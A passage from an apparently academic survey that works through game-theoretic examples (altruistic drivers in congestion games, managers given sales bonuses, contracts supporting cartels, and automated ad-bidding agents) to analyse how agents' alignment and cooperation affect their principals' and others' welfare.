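The road game with three drivers shows how altruism can do harm. Suppose the main roads are slower and take two minutes per car, while the side roads still take one. If everyone takes the short route, each trip lasts 3 minutes. In the jam, where everyone takes the long route, each trip lasts 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. The effects of driver 1 leaving the jam alone are:

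| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Driver 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on long routes | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Driver 1 takes the short route | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| Drivers 1 and 2 take the short route | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| All on short routes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A selfish agent leaves the jam because doing so saves it a minute. The short route is its best reply whatever the others do, so selfish agents always reach the best outcome and the price of anarchy is 1. An agent that cares only about the total has no reason to leave, because the total is 27 whether it leaves or stays. The jam is therefore an equilibrium for full altruists, and the price of anarchy is 3.

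With the midpoint and the maximum norm, the agents' CA rises from 1/7 to 1 as they go from selfish to fully altruistic, while each agent's IA falls from 1 to about 0.62. In the jam, no agent makes an individual mistake, since staying is a best response. The agents lack only collective capability. A single message proposing that everybody take the short route would be enough, because every agent and every passenger prefers that outcome.

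When all agents have the same α, their costs add up to a fixed multiple of the passengers' total delay, as Chen and colleagues point out. (With *n* agents, the multiple is 1 − α + α*n*.) The agents as a group therefore rank outcomes exactly as the passengers do. If the agents cooperated fully, the passengers would lose nothing, however low the IA, so the lower IA alone does not explain the loss. The misalignment term in Theorem 1 does not reflect this because it treats each agent separately.

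More generally, if the main roads take *k* minutes per car, with *k* between 1 and 2, an agent that leaves the jam saves its own passenger *k* − 1 minutes and adds 1 minute in total to the others' trips. The agent counts each minute of the others' time as α minutes of its own passenger's, so the jam is stable exactly when α is at least *k* − 1. For any α, the drivers' worst case is therefore a game in which the main roads take 1 + α minutes per car, and its ratio is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

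Each point on this curve from 2.5 to 3 comes from a version of the game with a different *k*. With *k* = 1, the jam is an equilibrium at every α, and its total delay is always 2.5 times the minimum. With *k* = 2, the jam isn't an equilibrium until α reaches 1. The formula gives an upper bound for all games with linear delays. It doesn't imply that altruism makes traffic worse in a given city, or that it usually does.

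### Roads where altruism helps

The two self-driving cars fall under the last row of the table of limits, where each driver picks a single link from the same set. When both cars are on the autobahn, a car that moves to the beachfront raises its own delay from 6 to 7 and lowers the other's from 6 to 3, so it will move if α is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, having both cars on the autobahn is still an equilibrium, and its ratio of 1.2 equals the limit 4/(3 + α), so this game is a worst case for that α. Above 1/3, the cars take different roads in every pure equilibrium, which gives them the lowest total delay.

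When each driver uses only one link, a switch affects only two links, and each extra car on a link adds more to the total delay than the one before. So if moving any one car would not reduce the total, moving several would not either. Full altruists therefore cannot get stuck as they can on the longer routes, but this holds only for pure equilibria, where no driver chooses at random. Chen and colleagues consider *m* drivers who each choose one of *m* links at random, where the delay on a link is again the number of cars on it. These random choices are an equilibrium at every α, and the expected total delay is 2*m* − 1, compared with a minimum of *m*. Ten altruistic drivers may therefore take 19 minutes in total on average instead of 10, because they have no way to decide who takes which link.

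A player can also be worse off even when the total improves. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) defines a *price of cooperation* for each player, which is the ratio of the player's worst equilibrium cost when players put weight on others' costs to its worst equilibrium cost when they don't. For fully altruistic cars, this ratio is 7/6 for each car, since either may end up on the beachfront with a delay of 7 instead of 6. Yet the worst equilibrium total falls from 12 to 11.6, the expected total when each car randomly takes the autobahn with probability 4/5.

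Concern for others is also more reliable when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) contrasts games that have a limited number of drivers with games that have infinitely many tiny ones. It reports an earlier result that, with infinitely many, the price of anarchy falls as all drivers become more altruistic. Kleer and Schäfer prove a similar result for a limited number of drivers. If every equilibrium among full altruists is optimal in some class of games with linear delays, then the price of anarchy in that class never rises as α goes from 0 to 1. This covers *series-parallel* networks, which are built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side, provided that all drivers share a start and a destination.

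Both results assume that everyone is equally altruistic, which seems unlikely when different people choose different cars. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies a mixture of fully altruistic traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and selfish human commuters, again with infinitely many small drivers. Even on series-parallel networks, adding altruists can increase total congestion compared with an all-selfish population. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0% or 100%. It also grows when delays rise more steeply with traffic. Brown proves that the worst-case harm from any such mixture exceeds the price of anarchy for selfish traffic.

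Some results for mixtures are encouraging. For identical drivers who each use one link, Chen and colleagues show that if half are full altruists and the rest are selfish, total delay at a pure equilibrium is at most 1.2 times the minimum, compared with 4/3 when all are selfish. But for linear delays in general, their upper bound for a population that includes both full altruists and selfish drivers is 7, though they do not show that any game reaches it. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) looks for conditions that guarantee an improvement when part of the traffic is altruistic and the rest is selfish. A city relying on altruistic cars would need to know whether its roads meet such conditions.

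### The best equilibrium

The *price of stability* compares the best equilibrium, instead of the worst, with the best possible outcome. It falls as agents become more altruistic, both for linear delays and for cost sharing. At α = 1, where agents care only about the total cost, it is exactly 1, because no agent can lower that total by leaving the best possible outcome.

For values of α in between, the proof uses Rosenthal's *potential*, which assigns a number to each outcome. On a road that takes one minute per car, *x* cars contribute 1 + 2 + … + *x* to it. When one driver changes route, the potential changes by exactly as much as that driver's own delay, so the outcome with the lowest potential is an equilibrium. For altruistic agents, the outcome that minimises (1 − α) times the potential plus α times the total delay is an equilibrium. This mixture lies between (1 + α)/2 times the total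 delay and the total delay, so the equilibrium that minimises it has a total delay of at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum. Kleer and Schäfer improve this to the exact limit, (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α), which falls from about 1.58 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1.

In a cost-sharing game with ten selfish players, the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93, times the minimum. Chen and colleagues show that this upper bound falls linearly to 1 as α rises, while the bound for the worst equilibrium grows without limit. Altruism therefore widens the range of outcomes that may be stable in the worst games of this class, which makes the agents' ability to settle on a good one more important. Theorem 1 has no term for the price of stability, because CC measures progress only from the worst equilibrium. If agents could reliably find the best equilibrium but do nothing more,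 their CC would be 1 in the three-driver games, where that equilibrium is optimal, and 0 for the selfish cars, which have only one equilibrium.

### Choosing agents' goals to improve the guarantee

If a designer cares only about the worst equilibrium, it may do best with agents that give other cars less weight than selfish agents do. Kleer and Schäfer consider agents that count each of the other cars as 0.625 of a car when they estimate delays. This lowers the price of anarchy for linear delays from 2.5 to about 2.155, the lowest that this kind of adjustment can achieve. In the jam where every road takes one minute per car, such an agent would expect 4.25 minutes if it stayed and 3.875 if it left, so the jam is no longer an equilibrium. But the price of stability rises from about 1.58 to 2.01, so the designer gets a worse guarantee for agents that would have found the best equilibrium.

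Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions*, treat the choice of agents' goals as an engineering problem. The agents choose among resources, such as targets to cover, and each additional agent on a resource adds no more to welfare than the one before. With well-chosen goals, every equilibrium achieves at least a share 1 − *c*/*e* of maximal welfare, where *e* is about 2.718 and *c* ranges from 0, if the last agent on a resource adds as much as the first, to 1, if it adds nothing. The guarantee is therefore never below about 63 per cent, a price of anarchy of 1.58, and it matches that of the best efficient algorithms with a central coordinator. The limit of 2 for utility games, which altruism leaves unchanged, guarantees only half of maximal welfare but applies to a wider class of games.

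These designs require someone who can set every agent's goals, as the operator of a satellite fleet can. On a public road, each passenger chooses their own car, and a passenger who buys one with different goals may change how the other cars respond.

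## Managers rewarded for sales: misalignment that principals choose

Economists studied principals who deliberately choose agents whose goals differ from their own long before self-driving cars existed. A firm's owner may earn more by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit, because rival firms' managers respond to what this manager wants. This is called *strategic delegation*. The owner is the principal, the manager is the agent, and the owner deliberately lowers the manager's individual alignment (IA).

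John Vickers set out the idea in 1985 with managers who maximise profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987) let owners reward a mixture of profit and sales revenue. A manager rewarded this way counts only part of the production cost, and so acts as if each unit cost less to make. A bonus per unit has the same effect, and Lambertini and Trombetta's *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (1998) shows that the two versions are equivalent. They differ only when a product costs nothing to make, because revenue then equals profit and rewarding it changes nothing. The example below has no costs, so it uses Vickers's bonus.

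### How a bonus for sales can raise profit

Two firms sell the same product. Each manager chooses a quantity, *x*₁ or *x*₂, without knowing the other's choice, and the price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total quantity. With a bonus of θ₁ per unit, manager 1 maximises

*x*₁(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) + θ₁*x*₁

The first part is the firm's profit. The owners set the bonuses beforehand, and both managers know both bonuses. Each owner can lower its manager's fixed salary to offset the bonus, so the profits below exclude managers' pay.

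Manager 1's best response is to sell (1 + θ₁ − *x*₂)/2. Solving this together with the corresponding equation for manager 2 gives *x*₁ = (1 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)/3. If both managers are loyal, the bonuses are zero, each firm sells 1/3 at a price of 1/3, and each owner earns 1/9, or about 0.111.

Owner 1 would earn more if manager 2 expected firm 1 to sell 1/2. Manager 2 would then cut back to 1/4, the price would be 1/4, and owner 1 would earn 1/8. But manager 2 knows that a loyal manager 1 would not sell that much, because firm 1's most profitable quantity is 3/8 when firm 2 sells 1/4. A bonus of 1/4 per unit makes manager 1 want to sell 1/2. Owner 1 then earns 1/8, and owner 2, whose manager is still loyal, earns 1/16.

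Owner 2 can do the same. If the other owner's bonus is b, an owner's best bonus is (1 − b)/4, so both owners choose 1/5. Each firm then sells 0.4, the price falls to 0.2, and each owner earns 0.08.

| | Owner 2: loyal manager | Owner 2: bonus for sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1: loyal manager** | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.0625, 0.125 |
| **Owner 1: bonus for sales** | 0.125, 0.0625 | 0.08, 0.08 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners, and neither can escape it alone. An owner who dropped the bonus while the other kept paying 0.2 would earn only 0.071.

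Sending a loyal agent is the cooperative choice here, but it was the selfish choice in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where principals could instead send agents that cared about everyone's payoff. Whether loyal agents are good for the principals as a group therefore depends on which other agents they could send.

### Why the result reverses when firms compete on price

The bonus works because a manager who expects the rival to sell more will sell less. Economists call such choices *strategic substitutes*. Prices are usually *strategic complements*: if one firm charges more, the other's best response is to charge more too. When firms compete on price, an owner therefore gains from a manager who is less aggressive than a loyal one.

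Suppose the two products differ somewhat, so a firm that raises its price loses only some of its customers. At prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells 1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂/2 units and firm 2 sells 1 − *p*₂ + *p*₁/2. Production is still free. An owner now does best by charging the manager a small penalty, about 0.09 per unit sold, instead of paying a bonus.

| | Price 1 | Price 2 | Owner 1's profit | Owner 2's profit |
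|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers loyal | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Only owner 1 penalises sales | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Both owners penalise sales | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Cartel | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first owner to introduce the penalty makes a very small gain, and the rival makes a much larger one. If both owners introduce it, they recover a third of the profit they lost to competition between loyal managers. Sklivas likewise found that firms that delegate end up closer to perfect competition than profit-maximising firms when they compete on quantity, and closer to collusion when they compete on price.

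This case is awkward for the framework of Sourbut and colleagues because the managers' IA is below 1, yet making them loyal would lower each owner's payoff by 0.018.

Owners may also want an agent that is less capable. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study two firms that leave pricing to learning algorithms and choose only how fast the algorithms learn. Each algorithm sets either a high or a low price and gradually shifts towards whichever earns more. In their example, both firms earn 8 if both prices are high and lose 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the low-priced firm earns 9 and the other loses 3. The low price is better for each firm whichever price the other sets, so both algorithms eventually settle on it, however fast they learn.

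The firms care about how much they earn while their algorithms learn. Cutting the price gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if it is low, so an algorithm learns faster once its rival has started charging less. A firm whose algorithm learns quickly therefore shortens the period in which it profits from its rival's high prices. If both algorithms start by choosing the high price 90 per cent of the time and firm 2's learns at speed 1, firm 1 does best with a speed of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for some payoffs and starting points, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium. When cutting the price gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, each firm always wants its algorithm to learn faster.

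The algorithms' payoffs are always the same as the firms', so their IA is 1. (In auctions, by contrast, users of bidding agents can gain by misreporting their preferences to their own agents.) The firms limit their algorithms' individual capability (IC) rather than their alignment. As with the cars and the autobahn, an algorithm's IC is the probability that it makes the best choice, which here is the low price. This probability stays low for longer if the algorithm is slower.

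### Contracts that lead to cooperation

In the quantity game, the owners end up with 0.08 each partly because a simple bonus has a limited effect. Polo and Tedeschi explain in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* that a bonus changes how much a manager sells overall but not how strongly the manager reacts to the rival. If firm 2 sells one unit more, manager 1 always sells half a unit less. Each owner can therefore gain by pushing the rival back until both bonuses reach 1/5, which is the only equilibrium.

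Contracts that also depend on the rival's profit can change how a manager responds to changes in the rival's sales. Suppose each manager's pay is the firm's own profit, minus the number of units sold, minus three times the rival's profit. The manager's best response is then to sell exactly as much as the rival. An owner considering a more aggressive contract therefore knows that the other firm will match every extra unit. The owner's profit from selling *x* is *x*(1 − 2*x*), which is highest at *x* = 1/4. Both firms sell 1/4, and each owner earns the cartel profit of 0.125. The outcome is perfectly cooperative even though each manager's pay gives three times as much weight to reducing the rival's profit as to raising the owner's.

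Under this pair of contracts, two managers who each match the other could match at any quantity. Contracts with slightly weaker matching avoid this problem and still let the owners get as close to the cartel outcome as they like.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove more generally that if everyone knows what contracts the principals have signed with their agents, any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the larger game in which the principals first write contracts and the agents then play. Subgame perfection means that the agents would also respond rationally to contracts that nobody ends up signing. Polo and Tedeschi extend the range of supportable outcomes to every outcome, efficient or not, that gives each principal at least what they could secure alone. With rich enough contracts, delegation can therefore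 support inefficient outcomes as well as cooperation.

The principals therefore still have to agree on an outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that this may be impossible if the principals disagree about what would happen without an agreement. In the game of chicken, for example, neither driver will accept a compromise if each expects the other to swerve.

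They look for agreements that leave both players better off whatever would have happened. In their version of chicken, both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 8 and player 2 nothing, so player 2 would never choose it. The players agree to write their choices on paper instead, and sign a binding contract that turns each combination into real actions and payments. If player 1 writes "straight" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8. The players get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The contract also moves all the other payoffs halfway towards 5, so a crash on paper gives each player −2.

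The incentives are otherwise unchanged, so both players should write down whatever they would have done. In an earlier form of the idea, the players give their representatives altered utility functions. The principals choose this misalignment too, but they do so jointly and only if it can't hurt any of them.

### What happens if contracts are secret

All these results depend on rivals knowing an agent's goals. Katz argued in 1991 that most of the strategic effect disappears if contracts are secret, or if an owner can secretly renegotiate them. In the duopoly, manager 2 sells 0.4 when both managers have a bonus of 0.2. If owner 1 secretly cancels manager 1's bonus, manager 2 won't react, and manager 1, now loyal, will sell 0.3 and earn the owner 0.09 instead of 0.08. Everyone can work this out, so nobody believes in the bonuses and both firms go back to selling 1/3.

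Keeping the contracts secret raises these owners' profits from 0.08 to 0.111. But secrecy hurts them when the contracts support a cartel, because an owner could secretly tell the manager to sell 3/8 while the other firm sells 1/4, and earn 0.141 until the rival noticed. Once both owners expect this, their profits fall from 0.125 to 0.111.

Polo and Tedeschi reply that renegotiation need not destroy the effect if secret side payments waste some money and larger payments waste more. The original contract can then penalize any departure from the agreed quantity so sharply that the owner would lose more by compensating the manager than it would gain from the departure. The waste can be arbitrarily small. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe situations where delegation helps even though rivals can't observe it. Whether it helps depends on factors such as whether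 the game is repeated, how likely rivals are to find out, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Managerial compensation contracts in quantity-setting duopoly*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzís and colleagues let participants choose between pay that depends on the firm's performance relative to its rival and pay that mixes profit and revenue. As their model predicted, participants chose relative performance more often. Such contracts can support a cartel, but they can also make managers more aggressive, so the choice alone is not evidence of cooperation.

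Owners who interact repeatedly may be able to cooperate without special contracts. Lambertini and Trombetta study owners who cooperate until one of them cheats and then compete forever. The threat of permanent competition deters cheating only if owners care enough about future profit. The *discount factor*, the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period, measures how much they care. The higher the discount factor needed to deter cheating, the harder it is to keep the agreement.

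| Agreement between the owners | Required discount factor |
|---|---|
| Keep managers loyal, but let them compete | 0.31 |
| Form a cartel and choose quantities directly | 0.53 |
| Form a cartel by penalising sales, and let managers compete | 0.61 |

The last agreement is the most fragile because delegation makes cheating more profitable. An owner who cheats by offering a bonus earns 0.195 in that period, because the other firm's manager sees the bonus and cuts sales from 1/4 to 1/16. If the owners ran their firms themselves, the other firm would not react until the next period, and the cheating owner would earn 0.141.

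### Dividing the loss between control and cooperation

With bonuses of 0.2, each owner earns 0.08, which is 0.045 less than the 0.125 each would earn in a cartel. The managers are misaligned and also fail to cooperate. One way to measure how much of the loss is due to each failure is to correct one, see how much profit this recovers, and then correct the other.

| | Profit per owner | Gain |
|---|---|---|
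| **Loyalty first** | | |
| Sales-minded managers compete | 0.080 | |
| Loyal managers compete | 0.111 | 0.031 (control) |
| Loyal managers cooperate | 0.125 | 0.014 (cooperation) |
| **Cooperation first** | | |
| Sales-minded managers compete | 0.080 | |
| Sales-minded managers cooperate | 0.120 | 0.040 (cooperation) |
| Loyal managers cooperate | 0.125 | 0.005 (control) |

In the second calculation, the managers keep their bonuses but maximise their joint payoff, *Q*(1 − *Q*) + 0.2*Q*. They sell 0.6 in total at a price of 0.4, which gives each owner 0.12. The control failure accounts for 69 per cent of the loss if we correct it first and 11 per cent if we correct it second.

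Both calculations are arithmetically right. They differ because each owner's loss relative to the cartel is (*Q* − 0.5)²/2, which grows with the square of the excess quantity. The bonuses raise the total quantity from 0.5 to 0.6 when managers cooperate, and from 0.667 to 0.8 when they compete, where each additional unit does more damage. The bonuses therefore cause a large loss mainly because the managers compete, and competition causes a large loss partly because of the bonuses. Nothing in the game determines whether to attribute the loss from this interaction to the bonuses or to competition, and the same difficulty arises beyond this duopoly.

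Under price competition, even the sign of control's share of the loss depends on which failure is fixed first. When both owners penalise sales, each earns 0.037 less than in a cartel. Making the managers loyal first increases this loss by 0.018, so control's share is negative. If the managers cooperate first, making them loyal afterwards recovers 0.001, so control's share is positive.

Theorem 1 doesn't determine how to divide the loss between control and cooperation either. Suppose that in the quantity game each firm can sell anything from 0 to 0.5. With the midpoint and the maximum norm, each manager's IA is 5/7, the misalignment term is 0.143 and the cooperation term is 0.014. Their sum, 0.157, is a valid upper bound on the loss of 0.045, but it exceeds 0.125, the most an owner could lose. Treating the terms as shares of the loss would attribute 91 per cent to control, more than either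 calculation above.

A further reason to doubt that control failed at all is that the managers do exactly what their owners hired them to do, and an owner who replaced their manager with a loyal one would earn less. On this view, the whole loss comes from a failure of cooperation between the owners. Sourbut and colleagues mention strategic delegation as a related field but say they do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. Their model takes the agents' payoffs as given, so it represents the misalignment but not the reason for it.

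If someone made both managers loyal, each owner could raise their profit from 0.111 to 0.125 by bringing the bonus back. If the managers learned to cooperate, the owners would also have reason to change the bonuses. In Lambertini and Trombetta's model, managers collude only when their bonuses are equal. An owner who offers a higher bonus than the other therefore breaks up the collusion, and can't earn more than the 0.125 that loyal, colluding managers would bring. So the owners drop the bonuses and get the full cartel profit. Once the owners can respond, getting the managers to cooperate recovers the entire 0.045, while any gain from making them loyal is lost when the owners bring the bonuses back.

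### Counting the buyers

So far a loss has meant a loss to the owners. Their customers are neither principals nor agents, so the customers' welfare does not appear in either payoff table. A standard measure of it is *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay. With a price of 1 − *Q*, it equals *Q*²/2. The last column adds both owners' profits to this amount.

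| | Total quantity | Price | Profit per owner | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal managers cooperate (cartel) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Sales-minded managers cooperate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 0.420 |
| Loyal managers compete | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| Sales-minded managers compete | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 0.480 |

Including the buyers reverses the ranking. The two owners together earn 0.09 less under competition between sales-minded managers than under the cartel, but buyers gain 0.195. If a dollar counts equally whoever receives it, the highest possible total is 0.5, reached at a price of zero. The arrangement with misaligned and uncooperative managers falls only 0.02 short of this, while the one with perfectly loyal and cooperative managers has the lowest total in the table.

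Under price competition, the owners' choice of misaligned managers hurts buyers, because the penalty on sales raises both prices. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give regulators a similar warning based on their slow algorithms. Regulators need to know more than whether pricing software follows simple rules and will eventually settle on competitive prices, since firms may have chosen it because it gets there slowly.

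The principals' average welfare measures how well the agents serve their principals, but it leaves out everyone else the agents affect. For example, a competition authority may want to prevent pricing agents from having a high collective capability (CC).

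## Advertisers and their bidding agents: delegation in a deployed market

Owners who reward managers for sales are choosing a goal for an agent that will compete with other people's agents. Advertisers now make the same kind of choice when they set goals for automated bidding agents. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper et al., 2025) cites an estimate that automated bidding handles more than 80 per cent of online advertising traffic.

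When someone opens a web page or searches for a product, a platform auctions the advertising space on the page. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) divides this market into three layers. An advertiser (the principal) gives a bidding program (the agent) a simple instruction, such as a budget. The program turns the instruction into a bid for each space, and the auction determines who gets the space and at what price. The platform selling the space often supplies the advertiser's bidding program too.

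### From an instruction to a bid

The oldest instruction is a daily budget, within which the agent gets as many clicks or sales as it can. Another is a target, such as an average cost of at most $10 per sale. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, worked out how an agent should bid under these instructions when the other bids stay fixed. Suppose the platform predicts that an ad space will bring *v* sales, usually a small fraction of one. Under a budget, the agent should bid *v*/α, where α is the number of extra sales the agent would get if it could spend one more dollar. Under a target of *T* dollars per sale, it should bid *v*(*T* + 1/α). The agent can bid more than *T* per expected sale because the spaces it wins for less bring down its average cost.

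These formulas are optimal only in a *truthful* auction, where bidders maximize profit by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. A *second-price auction* for a single space, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is truthful. In a *first-price auction*, which Google's ad exchange adopted in 2019, the winner pays their own bid.

An agent that follows its target can still cause a large welfare loss. Suppose two advertisers each set a target of $1 per sale, and their agents bid for two ad spaces in second-price auctions.

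| | Sales from space X | Sales from space Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertiser 1** | 100 | 10 |
| **Advertiser 2** | 0 | 100 |

Agent 1 wins X for nothing, because advertiser 2 has no use for it. Agent 1 can therefore afford to bid $11 per sale, or $110 for Y, which beats agent 2's bid of $100. Advertiser 1 ends up with 110 sales for $100, about $0.91 each, which is within the target. Agent 2 can't win Y back without paying $110 for 100 sales, so the result is an equilibrium. The advertisers make 110 sales between them when they could have made 200.

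Whether control or cooperation has failed here depends on what advertiser 1 wants. If a sale is worth exactly $1 and the advertiser wants profit, the agent has cut profit from $100 to $10 by spending $100 on ten extra sales. Agents that maximised profit would bid $1 per sale, each advertiser would make 100 sales, and their average profit would be $95 instead of $5. In that case, the lost sales come from low individual alignment (IA). If advertiser 1 instead wants as many sales as the target allows, the agent serves its principal perfectly and cooperation has failed. Aggarwal and colleagues build their model on this second assumption. One reason for it, given by Nguyễn (2026) in *Efficiency of Proportional Mechanisms in Online Auto-Bidding Advertising*, is that many advertisers find it hard to put a money value on what they get.

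### Liquid welfare

Researchers usually measure the results of these auctions by *liquid welfare*, which is the sum, across advertisers, of each one's budget or the value of what it gets, whichever is smaller. According to the survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), they prefer this measure to ordinary welfare because no auction can reliably come close to the highest ordinary welfare when bidders face spending limits. A bidder with no money left can't outbid anyone, however much the space is worth to them.

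An example by Feng and colleagues shows how much the loss depends on the choice of welfare measure. Advertiser 1 values a batch of ad views at $100 but has only $1 to spend. Advertiser 2 values it at $1 and has plenty of money. At equilibrium, agent 1 buys the whole batch for $1. Ordinary welfare is then $100, the highest possible, but liquid welfare is only $1. Giving advertiser 1 a hundredth of the batch (worth $1) and advertiser 2 the rest (worth $0.99) would raise liquid welfare to $1.99, so the equilibrium achieves only about half of the possible liquid welfare.

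Liquid welfare also equals the most that a fully informed seller could charge, and it ignores how much the advertisers actually pay. Suppose two advertisers with no spending limits each value a space at $1. Their agents bid the price up to $1, which leaves both advertisers with no profit, yet liquid welfare is at its maximum. If the agents colluded, one could win the space for a cent. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 in liquid welfare and nearly 100 in the advertisers' profits if a cent is the lowest bid that they can reach by colluding and an equilibrium bid of $0.99 leaves the winner a cent. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) proves that in a broad class of auctions where winners pay what they bid, the seller's revenue at a *pacing equilibrium* is exactly equal to liquid welfare. (In such an equilibrium, each agent scales all its bids by one factor to stay within budget.)

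The guarantees below therefore concern the whole market, including the seller. They can't be used directly in Theorem 1, which bounds the average loss of the principals alone.

### How much of it equilibria preserve

Aggarwal and colleagues prove that if every agent maximises sales under spending constraints, and each auction is truthful and sells one space, any equilibrium reaches at least half of the highest possible liquid welfare. In the example with spaces X and Y, the equilibrium reaches 55 per cent, and this share falls towards 50 per cent as Y becomes less useful to advertiser 1.

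Later work covers other auctions and other goals:

| Agents | Auction | Highest price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| All maximise sales within a target | First-price | 2 |
| All maximise profit, without budgets | First-price | 1.58 |
| Some maximise sales, others profit | First-price | 2.188 |
| All maximise profit within a budget | First-price | 2.188 |
| All maximise profit within a budget | Second-price | 2 |
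| All maximise profit within a budget | Generalised second-price | 2.582 |

As with altruistic and selfish drivers, a mixture of agents can be worse than either kind alone. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues bound the mixture by adapting the smoothness argument so that each kind of agent has its own constants. Like Roughgarden's, their bounds cover learning agents whose bids keep changing. They also show that a seller who can estimate what bidders would pay can improve the guarantee by setting minimum prices. The ratio approaches 1 as the estimates approach perfect accuracy.

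*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) gives the bounds for agents with budgets and also covers learning agents. The two second-price results assume that agents don't overbid. A generalised second-price auction sells several spaces on one page, and each winner pays the next bid down for every click. The paper also considers first-price auctions in which agents must scale all their values by a single multiplier. Among agents with budgets, the limit is still 2.188 for those that maximise profit, but earlier researchers found no limit for those that maximise sales, so whether there is any guarantee can depend on an agent's goal.

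The seller's rules also affect welfare loss. Nguyễn studies a platform that divides each space, or the chance of winning it, in proportion to the bids. If agents pay what they bid, the price of anarchy at pure equilibria is 2. Under a different payment rule, the price of anarchy approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, even though the agents keep the same goals and still do not cooperate.

All these ratios limit how much the agents' collective capability (CC) could matter, but none of the results measures CC itself.

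### Advertisers who choose their instructions strategically

The analysis so far treats the instructions as fixed, but an advertiser can state a smaller budget than it has. Feng and colleagues model this as a game in which each advertiser chooses a budget and a maximum bid, and the agents then reach a pacing equilibrium in first-price auctions. An advertiser may care about profit, or value each extra click less than the one before, but neither a budget nor a maximum bid can express these preferences. So even an honest advertiser's agent may have an IA below 1.

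Despite this, Feng and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium between the advertisers preserves at least half of the highest possible liquid welfare, and that no better guarantee is possible. In their proof, advertisers who have spent all they can afford, or who get at least as many clicks as in the best allocation, already contribute as much as they would there. The others would raise their budgets if prices were low, so they must face high prices. Because those prices are being paid, the total shortfall is no larger than the seller's revenue, which can't exceed the equilibrium's liquid welfare. The best allocation is therefore worth at most twice as much as the equilibrium.

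Pure equilibria do not always exist. For mixed equilibria, and for advertisers who don't know each other's preferences, Feng and colleagues prove only that liquid welfare is at least a quarter of the optimum.

The guarantee disappears if advertisers can state a maximum bid or a target cost but not a budget. In one example, 100 small advertisers each value a batch of ad views at $10,000 but have only $0.50 to spend. Two larger advertisers have $1 each and nearly always value the batch at $2, but occasionally have no use for it. Dividing the batch among the small advertisers would give a liquid welfare of $50. But none of them will risk bidding more than $0.50, because if both larger advertisers dropped out, a higher bid would win the whole batch and cost more than the advertiser has. The larger two therefore nearly always win, and liquid welfare is only about $2. As the number of small advertisers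 grows, the share of liquid welfare preserved shrinks towards zero. A budget solves the problem because a small advertiser can then bid high while its agent buys only what $0.50 will cover.

A second example shows how far liquid welfare can diverge from the advertisers' own interests. A batch of ad views is worth $10 to advertiser 1 and $8 to advertiser 2, and neither has a spending limit. In one equilibrium, both state budgets of $8 and agent 1 buys the whole batch. In another, they state budgets of $2.47 and $1.98, and their agents split the batch in proportion to those budgets.

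| Stated budgets | Liquid welfare | Seller's revenue | Advertisers' average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 and $8 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $1.00 |
| $2.47 and $1.98 | $9.11 | $4.44 | $2.33 |

The second equilibrium has lower liquid welfare because part of the batch goes to the advertiser who values it less. But the principals earn more than twice as much as in the first.

### Misreporting to one's own agent

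Two papers by Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan describe users who gain by lying to their own agents. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), each user tells a learning agent what an item is worth, and the agents then bid against each other many thousands of times. The agents gradually shift towards bids that would have earned more in past auctions.

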